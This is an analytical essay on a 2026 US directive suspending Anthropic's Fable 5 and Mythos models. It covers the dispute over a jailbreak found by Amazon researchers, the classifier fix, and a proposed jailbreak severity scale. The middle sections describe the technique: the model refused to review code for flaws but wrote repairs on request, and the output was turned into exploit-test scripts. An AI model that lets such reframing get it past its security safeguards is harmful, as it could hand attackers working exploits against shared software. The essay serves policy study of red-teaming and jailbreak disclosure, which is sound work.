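Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the night of the shutdown, called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak". Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that if the government recalled models for flaws like this, no leading developer could release anything new.

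Anthropic supported this defence on 30 June with tests of other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

Anthropic gave other models the same work, which is better evidence than people usually offer that an output is already available. Five of the eight models were Anthropic's own, so much of the baseline came from its past releases. Kimi K2.7 matters more to the argument because people can download it and nobody can recall it.

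The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so it does not show whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to find a flaw that weaker models would miss. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this conclusion concerns the results in the report, and officials were also worried about what someone might obtain next.

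### Katie Moussouris's review

Anthropic privately sent the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris for her opinion. Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and she created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

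By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it produced repairs when the researchers asked for those instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. Programmers need a model to find a flaw, repair it and check that the repair works, and she called this "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She thought Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. Attackers would still have other models, including foreign open-weight ones that export controls couldn't restrict.

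However, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026), who covered the shutdown as it happened in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, pointed out in a later article that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Moussouris's argument is therefore a judgement that defenders would gain more than attackers. Defenders have an advantage with their own code, because they can install a repair as soon as they have one. Their advantage is smaller with widely used open-source software, which attackers can also read and other organisations may take months to update.

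About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper. Their letter is useful evidence of what other models could do, but it isn't an independent check on her account of the paper.

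Anthropic chose Moussouris, which is a reason for treating her review with some caution, but she gave a detailed description that Amazon or the government could have contradicted. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". That might help explain why her review didn't persuade them, but it doesn't affect whether she was right.

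### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from officials' comments to reporters. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account. As Nolan reports, he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. Sacks said the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused.

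A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios about a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. The source said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. This helps explain why Anthropic did not persuade the administration by arguing that other models could produce the outputs in Amazon's report. The official was comparing the models' overall capabilities. A weaker model can match Fable 5 on an easy task and still be much less dangerous if its safeguards fail completely.

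Semafor reported that the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Without that evidence, the suspicion adds little to the case for the shutdown.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China.

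Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. It had refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose unless the agreement excluded autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export controls.

### The case against Anthropic

Even if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, officials had good reasons not to take the company's word for it.

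Anthropic was judging its own product when it had a great deal to lose. It had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and investors had valued it at $965 billion. It chose the models for the comparison, ran the tests and picked the outside reviewer. It later reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is significant support because CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, but the quotation is Anthropic's description of CAISI's view.

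The safeguards also failed to block something Anthropic had set them to block. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* points out that Fable 5 was not supposed to search for vulnerabilities in this way. Anthropic answers that the request fell within its wide safety margin. On that view, a few failures in the margin are expected, and its purpose is to keep them from doing harm.

The exploit demonstration is harder to explain this way. When Anthropic later listed what its classifiers should block, it rated developing exploits as high-risk and finding flaws that other tools can find as lower-risk. Anthropic described everything in Amazon's report as routine defensive work, and Moussouris described the scripts as tests of repairs. If they are right, the same code can be a prohibited exploit or a routine test depending on who asks for it and why, which a classifier often can't determine.

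The best argument for the government is that it had to decide before anyone had established how serious the jailbreak was. On 12 June officials had Amazon's report, warnings from other companies and Anthropic's assurance that the problem was small. Anthropic did not publish its eight-model comparison until 30 June. Anthropic had also said publicly that Mythos-class abilities were dangerous, and, as the security researcher Peter Girnus put it, "eventually a government takes you at your word." The company had just released a model with those abilities to the public.

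If officials shut the model down and the jailbreak proved harmless, they could restore access, but they could not undo a major cyberattack. The same reasoning supported Pliny's decision to withhold a jailbreak in July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider even limited jailbreaks dangerous when they concern high-risk subjects, so calling one "narrow" doesn't show that it is safe.

This argument supports a pause, but not every part of the one the government imposed. Anthropic could hardly train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the demand to fix the flaw or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it. The order also cut off organisations using Mythos 5 for defence. They already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new.

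Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because the government was relying on powers designed for other things. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Amazon first reported the flaw privately to the developer, as supporters of coordinated disclosure recommend, but the two companies had not agreed on how serious it was when officials became involved. Being able to go to the government gives someone who finds a flaw some of the power that Schneier thought researchers got from threatening to publish, without giving attackers a working technique. But a company might become less willing to invite outside tests if it can lose its main product over one report. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned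 that the order could also make AI companies less open with the government.

### What the fix achieved

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging.

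Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She appears to have been wrong about the reported technique, but right that the fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The 99% figure applies to that technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles another approach to the same goal. In late July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that its testers had found no universal jailbreak, which is some outside evidence that the repaired model was hard to attack.

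It is unclear how much harm the fix prevented. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit. An attacker who wanted only those results could probably still get them. If Anthropic's availability argument is correct, the fix did little to stop attackers and made the model slightly worse for everyone else. The fix was more useful if the technique would also have worked on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve.

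Besides a classifier, the government gained several commitments from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety, Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. Earlier access should make it easier to settle a dispute about severity before a release, when a delay affects fewer people.

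### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. While the models were offline, Politico reported that the two sides were discussing a framework for judging future cases. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June, then published a fuller draft, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

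The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor reaches a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is the scale's name for uplift. It gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
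- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets full marks if it is public.

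The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the assessor stops. Otherwise they add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it because the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because it would be much more dangerous if combined with another jailbreak.

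In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have scored high on capability gain, and its other three scores would have counted towards a serious rating. A jailbreak that produces the same output today scores zero on capability gain, so it is rated CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works every time.

The rating measures what the jailbreak adds, not how dangerous the flaw is. An attacker can still use Log4Shell to do serious damage to a server that nobody has updated since 2021. But they don't need a jailbroken model to find the flaw, so blocking the jailbreak would not protect the server.

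### How the scale treats the two sides

The textbook argument is decisive in this system, because a jailbreak that adds nothing can't rise above level 0. But anyone making that argument has to compare the output with actual tools. The jailbreakers' argument also carries weight, because a technique can work on many tasks even when its output looks unimpressive, and the breadth score counts that against the developer's safeguards.

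The discoverability score favours private reporting, but it could also reward researchers for publishing unless Anthropic responds quickly to private reports as well. Publishing a jailbreak that gives attackers some real help may move it to a higher level, and Anthropic plans to base its response on the level, so publishing could lead to a faster fix.

The scale would probably have produced the same disagreement over Amazon's report. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was zero, which makes the finding CJS-0. An official who thought the technique gave attackers even a small advantage would have scored the other axes too. Those scores might have been high, because an ordinary request to repair code takes little skill with AI models and someone else could easily think of it. A small difference on the first axis could therefore have put the two ratings far apart. Using the scale would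 at least have shown both sides that they needed to test whether there was any capability gain.

### What the scale leaves open

SecurityBrief New Zealand explains that a technique counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available, or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires. "Widely available" could mean a free scanner, a paid chatbot or an open-weight model that needs expensive computers, so somebody has to decide which tools belong in the baseline. Attackers have access to different tools, so a jailbreak that adds nothing for one attacker might help another a great deal.

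If developers choose the baseline, each has an incentive to include strong rival models so that it can call its own jailbreaks informational. Outsiders could check the choice only if they had access to the jailbreak and the models. An independent assessor such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute would have less reason to favour the company. But Anthropic's experience in June shows why developers might also worry about a government's motives.

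In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A shared proposal makes companies more likely to describe jailbreaks in the same terms, but it does not by itself give anyone outside the industry a say in the ratings or commit a government to using them.

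Small gains can also add up, even if no single jailbreak scores high. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, finds 10% more software flaws than the best widely available model, and then becomes widely available itself. After five such models, an attacker could find about 61% more flaws than at the start.

A similar problem arises when several minor jailbreaks each help with a different step of an attack. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a rating if findings are worse in combination, but they have to notice the connection first. They may miss it if the reports go to different companies, or if an earlier assessor rated one finding's capability gain as zero and set it aside.

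The draft also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. This makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks, which few people could attempt without expert-level help. But a jailbreak that doesn't help experts could still let thousands of novices carry out routine attacks, which might do more harm in total. The assessor would have to decide whether to compare the jailbroken model with what experts can already do or with what novices could do on their own.
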